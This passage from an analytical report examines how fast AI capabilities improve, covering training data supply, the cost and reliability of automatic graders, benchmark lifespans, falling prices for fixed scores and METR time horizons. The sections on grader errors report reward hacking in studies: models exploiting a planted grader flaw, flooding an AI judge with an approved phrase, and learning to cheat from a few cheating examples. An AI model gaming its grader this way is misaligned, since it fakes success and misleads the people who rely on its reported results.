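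Small tests can also miss a good idea. The Chinchilla rule might have failed one, because its benefit nearly vanishes at the scales where Kaplan and colleagues worked. The transformer would have passed, since it already had an eightfold advantage over LSTMs in Gundlach and colleagues' smallest comparison. METR notes that confirming a change to the pre-training of a leading model can cost millions of dollars in compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. Trials that find candidate improvements are therefore inexpensive, but confirming the most important ones costs a lot.

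Efficiency gains from AI algorithms depend on compute, as Gundlach and colleagues measured, rather than on physical scaling. This favours developers with large budgets, who can both discover and use methods that depend on compute.

### An illustrative design structure matrix

Coupling is the hardest item on the checklist to assess for AI. The matrix below is an illustration, not a measurement. As before, each column shows what a change to that component affects. Entries marked "tested" have some experimental support, and those marked "judged" rest only on how developers build models.

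| Affected component | Architecture | Optimizer | Data mix | Numerical precision | Post-training | Tools around the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | itself | – | – | – | – | – |
| Optimizer | tested | itself | – | judged | – | – |
| Data mix | tested | – | itself | – | – | – |
| Numerical precision | judged | judged | – | itself | – | – |
| Post-training | judged | judged | judged | – | itself | – |
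| Tools around the model | – | – | – | – | judged | itself |
| Coupling, d | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The evidence for the first tested entry is that transformers train more efficiently with the Adam optimizer, while most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers. Gundlach and colleagues also had to find a separate learning-rate rule for each architecture. The second entry rests on the research behind Chinchilla scaling, which found that a larger network needs proportionally more text. This finding supports a link to the amount of data but not to the mix of data.

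Only a change to the architecture itself affects it, so its best route has a coupling of 5. Every other component has a route with a coupling of 2 or less, so d* is 5 and the architecture is the bottleneck. McNerney and colleagues' model predicts irregular jumps for a design with one bad bottleneck, which fits the finding that two changes brought most of the gains. But if only the tested entries count, d* falls to 3. With γ at 1, a tenfold cost cut would then take 1,000 times as many trials instead of 100,000. The result depends too much on the judged entries for anyone to base a forecast on this matrix.

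The matrix also treats architecture as one component, although the overlap in the retro transformer arose mostly between parts of the architecture. Dividing the architecture into several components would change d*. Unlike the maker in McNerney and colleagues' model, a developer doesn't have to accept or reject a change together with all its side effects. After changing the architecture, the developer can test several learning rates on short runs and keep the best. This kind of coupling means more runs per trial, but it doesn't make success much less likely.

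A company could test the entries based on judgment by changing components separately and in pairs, then checking whether each pair's combined gain equals the product of the separate gains. For six components, this would take 22 runs (one baseline, six with a single change and 15 with a pair of changes), plus any runs for retuning. The results would show which pairs interact, but not which component has to adapt to the other. The company would need to repeat the test at a larger scale to see whether the same pairs still interact.

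## Training data and evaluation

AI companies use tasks with automatic graders both to test models and to train them through reinforcement learning, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter. An employee of one supplier of these tasks estimated that demand for training tasks is 10 to 20 times the demand for benchmarks. Pre-training still relies mainly on human-written text, which needs no grader but is in limited supply.

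### The supply of text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text good enough to train on, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate allows for training on the same text more than once. They gave an 80% chance that the largest training datasets would reach that size between 2026 and 2032.

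*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while pre-training compute quadruples. Training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to Bengio and colleagues. At that pace, a stock of text ten times as large would last only two and a half years longer. Libraries can't add much either. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) describes a 242-billion-token dataset from Harvard Library's collections, which is less than 0.1% of 300 trillion.

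The date also depends on how developers divide compute between text and network size. Many train a smaller network on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a smaller network is cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that using five times the recommended ratio of text to network size would exhaust the stock by 2027, and using a hundred times the ratio would exhaust it by 2025.

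Their estimate has changed a great deal. In 2022 they put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and expected developers to use it up by 2024. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than books and scientific papers do, which raised the estimate fivefold. It rose by another factor of two to five with the finding that a model can train on the same text several times without much harm. Better filtering can add as much usable text as a large increase in supply, but improvements in filtering are hard to predict.

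### Learning more from the same text

*Will we run out of data?* also considers what happens if developers keep enlarging the model after the text runs out. The gains would match those from up to about a hundredfold increase in ordinary training compute, then level off. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) separates training into three cases, according to whether compute, data or model size limits the result. Cheaper compute helps much only when compute is the limit.

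Kim and colleagues studied the second case by training models on just 200 million tokens. With the usual methods, networks that were too large or trained for too many passes fitted the training text too closely and predicted new text less well. The researchers raised weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, to as much as 30 times its usual level, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained networks. They estimate that the usual methods would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well.

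That estimate assumes an unlimited number of networks, each of unlimited size, so no developer could get the full gain, but much of it seems practical. When Kim and colleagues distilled a group of eight networks into one, the single network kept 83% of the group's advantage.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, started with strong weight decay and added training on passages with some words hidden. This addition helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. If datasets need to grow 2.5-fold a year, a 5.17-fold gain postpones a shortage by 1.8 years, and a 1.3-fold gain postpones it by three or four months. Both are one-time gains measured on datasets about a million times smaller than the world's stock of text.

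Models could generate far more text to train on, known as synthetic data. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues judged that it reliably improved only fairly narrow abilities such as mathematics and coding. Kim and colleagues found a more general benefit at small scale, where a network distilled from another of the same size predicted new text better than the original did. The model that produces synthetic data therefore doesn't always need to be stronger than the one trained on it.

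Knowing which synthetic data to trust is harder. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic grading, including some in which a model took its own most common answer as correct. Training this way can help on small sets of questions, but in long runs on large sets the models eventually got worse. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% while the model's average reward kept rising. When researchers used a proof checker to test the most common answer, training worked almost as well as with the true answers (an average score of 35.40 compared with 35.56).

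Small amounts of bad synthetic data can also do a lot of damage. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers trained six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which earned their reward by cheating. Two of the models began to cheat within 100 steps of further training. Filtering out examples that did not really solve the task prevented this.

### Building graded tasks

A coding task might consist of a program with a bug and a set of tests that the repaired program must pass. In an office task, the model might have to summarise sales by region in a copy of a spreadsheet program. The copy is the task's environment, the software in which the model acts.

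Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly gave prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, but said complex software work could cost $20,000. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, puts the price of a copy of a website at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds. An accurate copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost about $300,000.

AI can write environments much more cheaply. *The Training Grounds* (2026) cites an average cost of about $4 per environment for AutoEnv, an automated system. But a cheap environment may be useless. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many copied websites are too buggy to train on, and several interviewees named quality control as the main obstacle to making more tasks. Graders usually need many revisions before models stop exploiting them.

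A bad task also wastes compute. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* gives the example of a model that makes 64 attempts at a task, each using 500,000 tokens at $15 per million. This costs $480 per training run, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five runs. Mechanize sells training tasks, so it benefits if expensive ones look worthwhile, and a developer's own cost per token may be well below $15. But even at a third of that price, the compute would cost as much as many training tasks do.

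Training tasks also become too easy as models improve, so developers have to keep replacing them with harder ones. The usual training method compares a model's attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if they all succeed or all fail. Interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of including a success. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the success rate reached about 70%.

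The table applies the checklist to three kinds of data. The ratings for coupling are judgements.

| Feature | Public text | Mathematics and coding tasks | Tasks in copied workplace software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit size | One document, almost free to copy | One problem and its grader | A program costing $20,000 to $300,000, plus its tasks |
| Customization | Little | Some, because each code project needs its own setup | High, because each product and occupation needs its own |
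| Coupling | Low | Moderate, because the difficulty must suit the model | Higher, because a change to the software can also break graders |
| Time to check quality | Short, with automatic filters | Longer, because models look for flaws in the grader | Longest, because it also takes someone who knows the job |

Text does best on the checklist, but developers have already used much of it. More of the growth in data will have to come from the other columns, where work in one field helps less in others. One supplier told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks were easy to create but did less to improve other abilities. Copying a finished environment costs almost nothing, but companies pay four to five times as much for exclusive use as for shared access, which keeps the environment from competitors.

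The need for people who can tell a good task from a bad one is probably a tighter limit than money. Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, while OpenAI's research compute for 2026 is projected to cost about $19 billion. A company could pay for more tasks by shifting some of its compute budget.

### A grader that errs 20% of the time

The complexity model assumes that the choice to keep or drop a change after each trial is always correct. Suppose instead that a developer tries 100 changes, of which 10 would each improve performance by 1% and 90 would each make it 1% worse, and that the grader is wrong about 20% of each kind.

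| Grading | Good changes kept | Bad changes kept | Approximate net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 10 | 0 | +10% |
| 20% errors, one check | 8 | 18 | −10% |
| 20% errors, must pass three checks | 5.1 | 0.7 | +4.4% |

The grader is right four times out of five, yet the product gets worse. If g is the share of changes that are good and e is the error rate, the average effect of a trial, in units of one good change, is

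g(1 − e) − (1 − g)e = g − e

The developer progresses only if the error rate is lower than the share of good changes. If half the changes were good, the developer would progress at 60% of full speed with the same grader (0.3 instead of 0.5). In McNerney and colleagues' model, successes become rarer as a technology improves, so a grader that is accurate enough today may not be later. The example is pessimistic in one respect, because many failed ideas are harmless.

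Repeated checks help a great deal. Only changes that pass one check go on to the next, so three rounds take 136 checks, compared with 100 for a single round. However, three rounds also reject almost half the good changes, and repetition works only if the errors are independent. If a test suite never tries a certain input, it will miss a bug triggered by that input every time it runs.

### Errors during training

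Reinforcement learning is less sensitive to random errors than this keep-or-drop example, because it compares attempts with one another instead of accepting each one outright. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how fast a model learns from an imperfect grader. The key quantity is

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

The model learns if J is positive, learns nothing if J is zero, and gets worse if J is negative. When the rate of each kind of error is 20%, J is 0.6.

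The grader's errors slow learning more when the model is already good, so they are a bigger problem for a developer trying to make a good model reliable. According to Rad and colleagues' equation, a model that gets half its answers wrong learns at 60% of the speed it would with a perfect grader. At 10% wrong, it learns at 41% of that speed, and at 1% wrong, at only 15%. By then, most of the answers the grader rejects are right, which obscures the few real mistakes.

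Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested the effect of random grading errors by training models to write short Python programs. They reversed every test result in 20% of the groups of attempts at a problem, choosing new groups each time. The final score was within one percentage point of the score with correct grading, although the 95% interval includes a loss of up to 2.9 points. Reversing the results of individual attempts did more harm. At a 10% error rate, it lowered the best score by almost four points in both models, with one or two runs for each.

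*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, but for a different kind of error. Its answer key contained wrong answers taken from the model's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was. The errors in Plesner and colleagues' study changed from one pass to the next and partly cancelled out, whereas an error in an answer key reinforces the same mistake every time.

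The worst grading errors are those a model can learn to cause. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the grader had a planted flaw that made it accept wrong answers containing the word "python". The model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. In another, 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", because the language model acting as judge tended to approve it. A grader's overall error rate is a poor measure of this danger, because errors that are rare at first become common once the model learns to cause them.

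The table gives error rates from Gupta and Joshi's survey, with J calculated from them.

| Grader | Material | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules that compare final answers | Competition mathematics | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge | Competition mathematics | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Weak language model with a list of criteria | Medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
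| Weak language model with a list of criteria | Science | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

The 20% example is therefore realistic for some graders in use. The medical and scientific figures may make those graders look more accurate than they are, because researchers measured them against the judgments of other models. Rule-based graders usually err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form, such as "0.5" instead of "1/2". Tests for code more often err by accepting incorrect code. When researchers searched hard for incorrect fixes that would pass the tests, they found one for 28.5% of the tasks in a sample from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark.

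Graders can also become less accurate as models improve. One grader without reference answers caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one, probably because a strong model's mistakes look more convincing. Evaluation could then become the bottleneck even if the grader stayed the same. Some flaws are cheap to fix, though, and an automated process repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60.

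### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics has the best grader of any field. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the rules. A model can therefore try many proofs and keep whichever one passes, without a person having to judge them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites machine-checked results on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow, and on the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

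The formal statement may still not match the problem that people had in mind. A mistranslated statement may be trivial or impossible to prove. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that reported 4,833 faults, including mistranslations. The auditors proved 398 of these faults mechanically. When a program translated ordinary answers into formal statements before proving them, 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct.

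Mathematicians need to check the formal statement of a famous problem only once, and they have good reason to do it carefully. With a training set of a million problems, someone has to check a million statements or accept some errors. Proof checking makes trials fast and accurate, but preparing new problems still takes work.

### Consistency on easy questions

A model that can solve a hard problem once may still sometimes fail an easy one. Kelly and colleagues measured this with 136 questions and three close variants of each, for a total of 544. One question shows a picture of several coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The researchers estimated how often a model would answer a question and its three variants correctly four times each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row.

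The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try, but they passed the 16-answer test on 86% of groups on average. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed it on 92.4%. The top five would have passed only about 60% of groups if their errors had been spread evenly over all the questions, so their mistakes are concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models in the study, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, so asking again would not help.

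About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image. More reasoning helped much less with these errors than with mathematics. When one model, Gemini 4 Carbon, reasoned at length instead of briefly, its consistency score rose from 55% to 98% on questions about mathematics and following rules, but only from 67% to 70% on vision questions.

The 14% failure rate doesn't apply to everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested whether they could give 16 correct answers in a row. The study is better evidence of how much metrics can differ. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 6.6 points below GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers but 29.4 points below it on consistency, so a benchmark with little room for improvement on one measure may still have plenty on another.

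### Judging research proposals

There is no automatic grader for choosing which idea to try. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested in *TASTE* whether models could make this choice for AI safety research. They generated proposals with a language model and asked experienced researchers to score them. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The estimated agreement between researchers rose from 53% to 68% after discussion and after keeping only the judgements they felt strongly about. Keeping only pairs of proposals with clearly different scores raised it to 77%, but left only 92 pairs.

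The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, 10 points above the 50% expected by chance, compared with 27 points above for the researchers. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, and most of the models were statistically indistinguishable from chance. In a rerun that Sarah Wang reported in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Models thus seem to have gained little at this task while improving quickly at tasks with automatic graders.

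The test also has weaknesses. It measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposal would succeed. Fable 5 also scored higher, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals addressed the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

A larger test needs a cheaper source of labels. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and used the reviewers' existing scores for the soundness of the method. Soundness is only part of whether an idea is worth pursuing. Carrying out a random sample of proposals to see which ones worked would be more convincing, but far slower and more expensive.

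### How long benchmarks last and what they cost

Some benchmarks now stay difficult for only months. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, appeared in March 2026. R&D World reports that every leading model scored below 1% at launch, although people could solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with an adapted one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz relayed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

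GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, one from the standard setup and one from the adapted setup, differ by 37 points although the model is the same. An analyst who compared an old standard score with a new adapted one would mistake a change in the surrounding software for progress in the model. The two runs cost $26,000 and $19,000.

Building a replacement takes a lot of work. Kelly and colleagues began writing questions in May 2026 and published in November. They completed 315 groups of questions and collected 1,260 human answers to check them. They dropped 64 groups because too few people got the original question right, and another 115 because of ambiguous wording, faulty answers or similar problems. That left 43% of the groups. The human answers took a median of 1.5 minutes each, or very roughly 30 hours altogether, so most of the effort probably went into writing and auditing the questions.

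A set of 500 graded tasks would cost between $100,000 and $1 million at the prices Barber and Denain report. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, expected that projects to improve capability evaluations would need $200,000 to $5 million over six months to two years. A benchmark that takes two years to build could be too easy by the time it is ready, unless its designers aim well beyond what current models can do.

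### Fast progress on benchmarks and at work

Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that AI improves quickly because developers can optimise directly for the scores by which they judge it. They don't need to understand why a change works, as long as the score goes up. Medicine can't develop this way, because trying thousands of treatments on patients would be dangerous and unethical. Optimising for scores also makes progress uneven, since abilities with a good benchmark improve faster than those without one. Nguyen suggests that models still struggle to keep learning over long periods partly because no strong benchmark exists for it.

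Nguyen also explains why a higher score may not mean better work. A model may have seen the questions in training, or it may rely on a shortcut, as image-recognition programs did when they identified cows by the grass behind them. Gupta and Joshi give an example from code, in which researchers trained a model with tests that let some wrong programs through. This inflated the model's training score by 8.37 points but changed its score on separate problems by only 0.20.

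Random rewards should teach a model nothing, yet training with them raised one model's score on a set of mathematics problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Most of the gain disappeared on newer problems. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the model had probably seen many of the older problems before, because when given 60% of a problem's text, it could reconstruct the rest in 55% of cases.

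Gains probably carry over better when the grader's standard is closer to that of the real work. In mathematics the two standards can be nearly identical, because a machine-checked proof of an open problem is a finished result. In software they overlap only in part. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the same tests while some make better design choices, which matter to the people who maintain the program. For an office task, the grader may check only the final spreadsheet, while a manager also cares whether the model asked about an ambiguous instruction. A company can measure the gap by giving successive models a fixed sample of its own past work that has been kept out of training. The people who normally approve such work would judge the results without knowing which model produced them.

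## Where AI capabilities fall among other technologies

A buyer of AI pays for the combined result of hardware, algorithms and data, so the price of reaching a fixed test score is AI's closest equivalent to watts per dollar for solar panels.

### The price of a fixed score

*The Price of Progress*, revised in March 2026, calculates the cost of running a model through GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified, or a set of competition mathematics problems. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price per token. The token counts come from Epoch AI's test logs. The prices cover April 2024 to November 2025 and come from the firm Artificial Analysis's price lists, recovered from the Internet Archive.

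The researchers dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. They then fitted

log(price) = b₀ + b₁ · logit(score) + b₂ · t

where t is time in years and the logit is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The coefficient b₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price when the score stays the same.

| Test | Data points | Yearly price fall, all models | 90% interval | Open-weight models only | Open-weight, after removing hardware |
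|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | ×5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | ×4.6 | ×3.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 42 | ×11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | ×4.7 | ×3.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | ×4.7 | 0.7 to 32 | – | – |

Anyone can run an open-weight model, so hosts compete and the price stays close to the cost. Prices have fallen faster across all models than among open-weight models alone, and the researchers attribute the difference to shrinking profit margins. In mathematics, the difference is a factor of 2.5 a year. On a logarithmic scale, margins account for 37% of the price fall, hardware for 15% and algorithms for 48%. For GPQA Diamond, margins account for 9%, hardware for 21% and algorithms for 70%. "Algorithms" here includes better training data and distillation.

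The hardware adjustment contains a small error. The researchers divide by 1.43, which would be right if the cost of computing fell by 30% a year, but their source gives a 30% annual rise in performance per dollar. Dividing by 1.3 instead would raise the algorithmic factor from about 3.2 to about 3.5. The correction hardly matters because the 90% interval for GPQA Diamond runs from 1.5 to 6.8.

The choice of models matters more. With every open-weight model included, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score falls by a factor of only 1.2 a year, which cheaper hardware alone could explain. Keeping only the best models is still right for this comparison, because Triulzi and Magee measured other technologies using only record-setting products.

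The rate of price decline also depends on which score is held fixed. The price of reaching the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, and that of the lowest range only 1.7-fold. The first model to reach a new score is often expensive to run, so later models can reach it at a much lower price. Earlier estimates by Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, but they used the price per token, not per test. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that averages 13-fold across reasoning, mathematics and science tests.

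Token prices fall more slowly when the comparison doesn't hold benchmark scores fixed. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that they halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models, falling by factors of 1.9 and 1.6 a year. Flagship prices show no clear trend, partly because reasoning models cost 31.5 times as much as other models on average. These figures understate improvement if the models in each tier also get better.

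### AI and other technologies in one unit

The table converts all figures to logarithmic rates and yearly factors. It treats Basnet and Magee's measured range of 3% to 65% and the patent-based figures in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* as exponents.

| Technology | Basis | Logarithmic rate | Factor a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors, the slowest of 28 domains | Measured, 1881–1993 | 0.03 | ×1.03 |
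| Average of 1,757 domains | Patents | 0.19 | ×1.21 |
| Integrated chips | Patents | 0.365 | ×1.44 |
| AI chips, arithmetic per dollar | Measured, 2023–2025 | 0.40 | ×1.49 |
| Price of a low GPQA Diamond score | Measured, 2024–2025 | 0.53 | ×1.7 |
| Optical telecommunications, the fastest of 28 domains | Measured, 1988–2002 | 0.65 | ×1.92 |
| Algorithms for running AI models | Measured, 2024–2025 | 1.2 | ×3.2 |
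| Price of a fixed GPQA Diamond score | Measured, 2024–2025 | 1.67 | ×5.3 |
| Network management software, the fastest of 1,757 domains | Patents | 2.29 | ×9.9 |
| Price of a fixed competition mathematics score | Measured, 2024–2025 | 2.46 | ×11.7 |

The two main AI prices fell 2.6 and 3.8 times as fast, on the logarithmic scale, as optical telecommunications improved. But the AI record covers 19 months, compared with 14 years for optical telecommunications. The rate of progress over a short period can be unusual, as the uneven progress of AI chips since 2023 shows.

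The fact that AI improves at close to the fastest patent-based rates is weak evidence that it belongs among them. The figure of 9.9 comes from extending an exponential curve well beyond most of the data, and a straight line through the same data gives about 1.8. The AI prices are more useful as a check on that curve. They show that a technology made largely of software can improve several-fold a year, at least for a while, which the straight line would not predict.

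### Why percentage points don't belong in the table

Percentage-point gains on a test depend on how hard the questions are and have to shrink as the score approaches 100%, so a gain of five points is not a rate of improvement.

Fogelson and colleagues describe a simple model that makes this clear. Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability 1 − ε, and one failure ruins the task. A model then completes the task with probability (1 − ε)^n. The longest task it can complete with probability q is

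n = log(q) / log(1 − ε) ≈ −log(q) / ε

where the approximation holds for small ε. If a developer cuts the error rate from 1% per step to 0.5%, the length of task that the model completes half the time doubles, from 69 steps to 138. A test of single steps would show a gain of half a percentage point. A test of 10-step tasks would show the score rising from 90% to 95%, and a test of 500-step tasks from 0.7% to 8%. All these figures describe the same improvement, but only the doubling can continue indefinitely.

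The right measure depends on what the user wants. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers: one who checks an AI's code every few hours and wants fewer errors, and another who wants to hand over longer and longer tasks. A cheap model will eventually be almost as good as the best one for the first engineer, but the second will keep noticing the difference.

### How much of frontier progress is spending

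A fall in the price of an old capability is different from progress at the frontier, where developers also spend more. Genewein and colleagues combine efficiency gains and higher spending in "effective compute", which counts a better algorithm as extra chips. They multiply annual growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to 10.

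| Source of growth | Factor a year | Logarithmic rate | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware per dollar | ×1.5 | 0.41 | 17% |
| Spending | ×2.5 | 0.92 | 38% |
| Algorithms | ×3 | 1.10 | 45% |
| All three | ×11.25 | 2.42 | 100% |

Only hardware and algorithms count as technical improvement, and together they improve by a factor of 4.5 a year. Genewein and colleagues also round this down, to 4. At a factor of 4 a year, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $244,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

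Spending and algorithms are less separate than they appear in the table. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured gain from algorithms appears only at large scale, so some of the factor of 3 would probably disappear if budgets stopped growing. The factor is also uncertain, and using 2 or 6 instead gives a total of 7.5 or 22.5.

Performance grows much more slowly than effective compute, which is an input. Fogelson and colleagues associate halving a model's error rate with a 90-fold increase in training compute, which would take roughly two years if compute grew tenfold a year and three years if it grew 4.5-fold a year.

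Developers and users have also spent more on each answer. According to *The Price of Progress*, the cost of running the highest-scoring model through the paper's three tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even as the cost of matching earlier scores fell. On GPQA Diamond, the odds of a right answer grew 3.7-fold a year among the best models at each price, but only 2.0-fold with the price held fixed. In competition mathematics, the increases were about 13-fold and 9-fold, so higher spending per question explains much less of the progress there.

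The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models make use of longer answers, so its gains cost money every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of any given capability falls quickly and that there is little data on the returns to reinforcement learning. The two positions are compatible. If the cost falls fivefold each year, an answer that costs $100 today would cost $4 in two years, but by then users of frontier models may be paying for answers to harder problems.

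### METR's time horizons

Time horizons avoid the ceiling on test scores. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled professionals with about five years' experience on each task and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

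GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed on another third, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model has even odds on every two-hour task. It also doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

GPT-4's horizon was 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, in early 2025, was about 50 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

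| Period | Doubling time | Factor a year | Logarithmic rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | ×3.6 | 1.29 |
| Since 2023, on METR's earlier tasks | 131 days | ×6.9 | 1.93 |
| November 2026 update | About 3.6 months | ×10 | 2.31 |

The first two rows come from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which gives 95% intervals of 162 to 223 days and 107 to 161 days. These rates don't belong in the same table as the prices, because a time horizon, like computations per second, isn't measured per unit of any resource. The same paper uses an estimate that algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons and additional compute for the rest. This is close to algorithms' 45% share of effective compute, though the two figures may be based on some of the same evidence.

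The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and METR warns that its earlier set of tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the recorded human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the doubling time could also be wrong.

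Equal multiples of human time don't represent equal increases in difficulty for AI either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential trend, but their result suggests that the doublings between 2 and 30 minutes, which came soon after GPT-4, represented less progress than the later ones.

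Time horizons have also grown faster than the simple model of steps predicts. If the horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate ε, it doubles whenever ε halves, which takes about two years if effective compute grows tenfold a year. The measured doubling time is four to seven months. A likely explanation is that the 90-fold figure comes from pre-training, whereas developers now train models directly on long tasks with automatic graders. Models can also detect and correct their own mistakes, so one wrong step doesn't always cause them to fail a task.

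### Which capabilities improve fastest

METR reports that time horizons in other domains also grow exponentially but start from very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The table lists rates for particular capabilities, which are only roughly comparable because they are based on different metrics.

| Capability | Can a program check the result? | Evidence on the rate |
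|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Yes | Price of a fixed score falls ×11.7 a year |
| Software | Yes, where good tests exist | Time horizon grows ×3.6 to ×10 a year |
| Science questions | Yes | Price of a fixed score falls ×5.3 a year |
| Image recognition | Yes | Compute for a fixed score falls ×2.5 a year |
| Robotics | Often, but each trial takes real time | About 20% a year, from patents |
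| Designing tests and judging arguments | No | No rate, but models are below human level |

The most striking recent AI results are in mathematics and software. In mathematics, Genewein and colleagues list a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes problem can blow up in finite time, and hundreds of manuscripts produced in a single batch. Their software examples include translating a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks, and finding, validating and drafting patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux.

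AI models appear much weaker at work that can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the explanation that reinforcement learning helps most where a program can check the answer.

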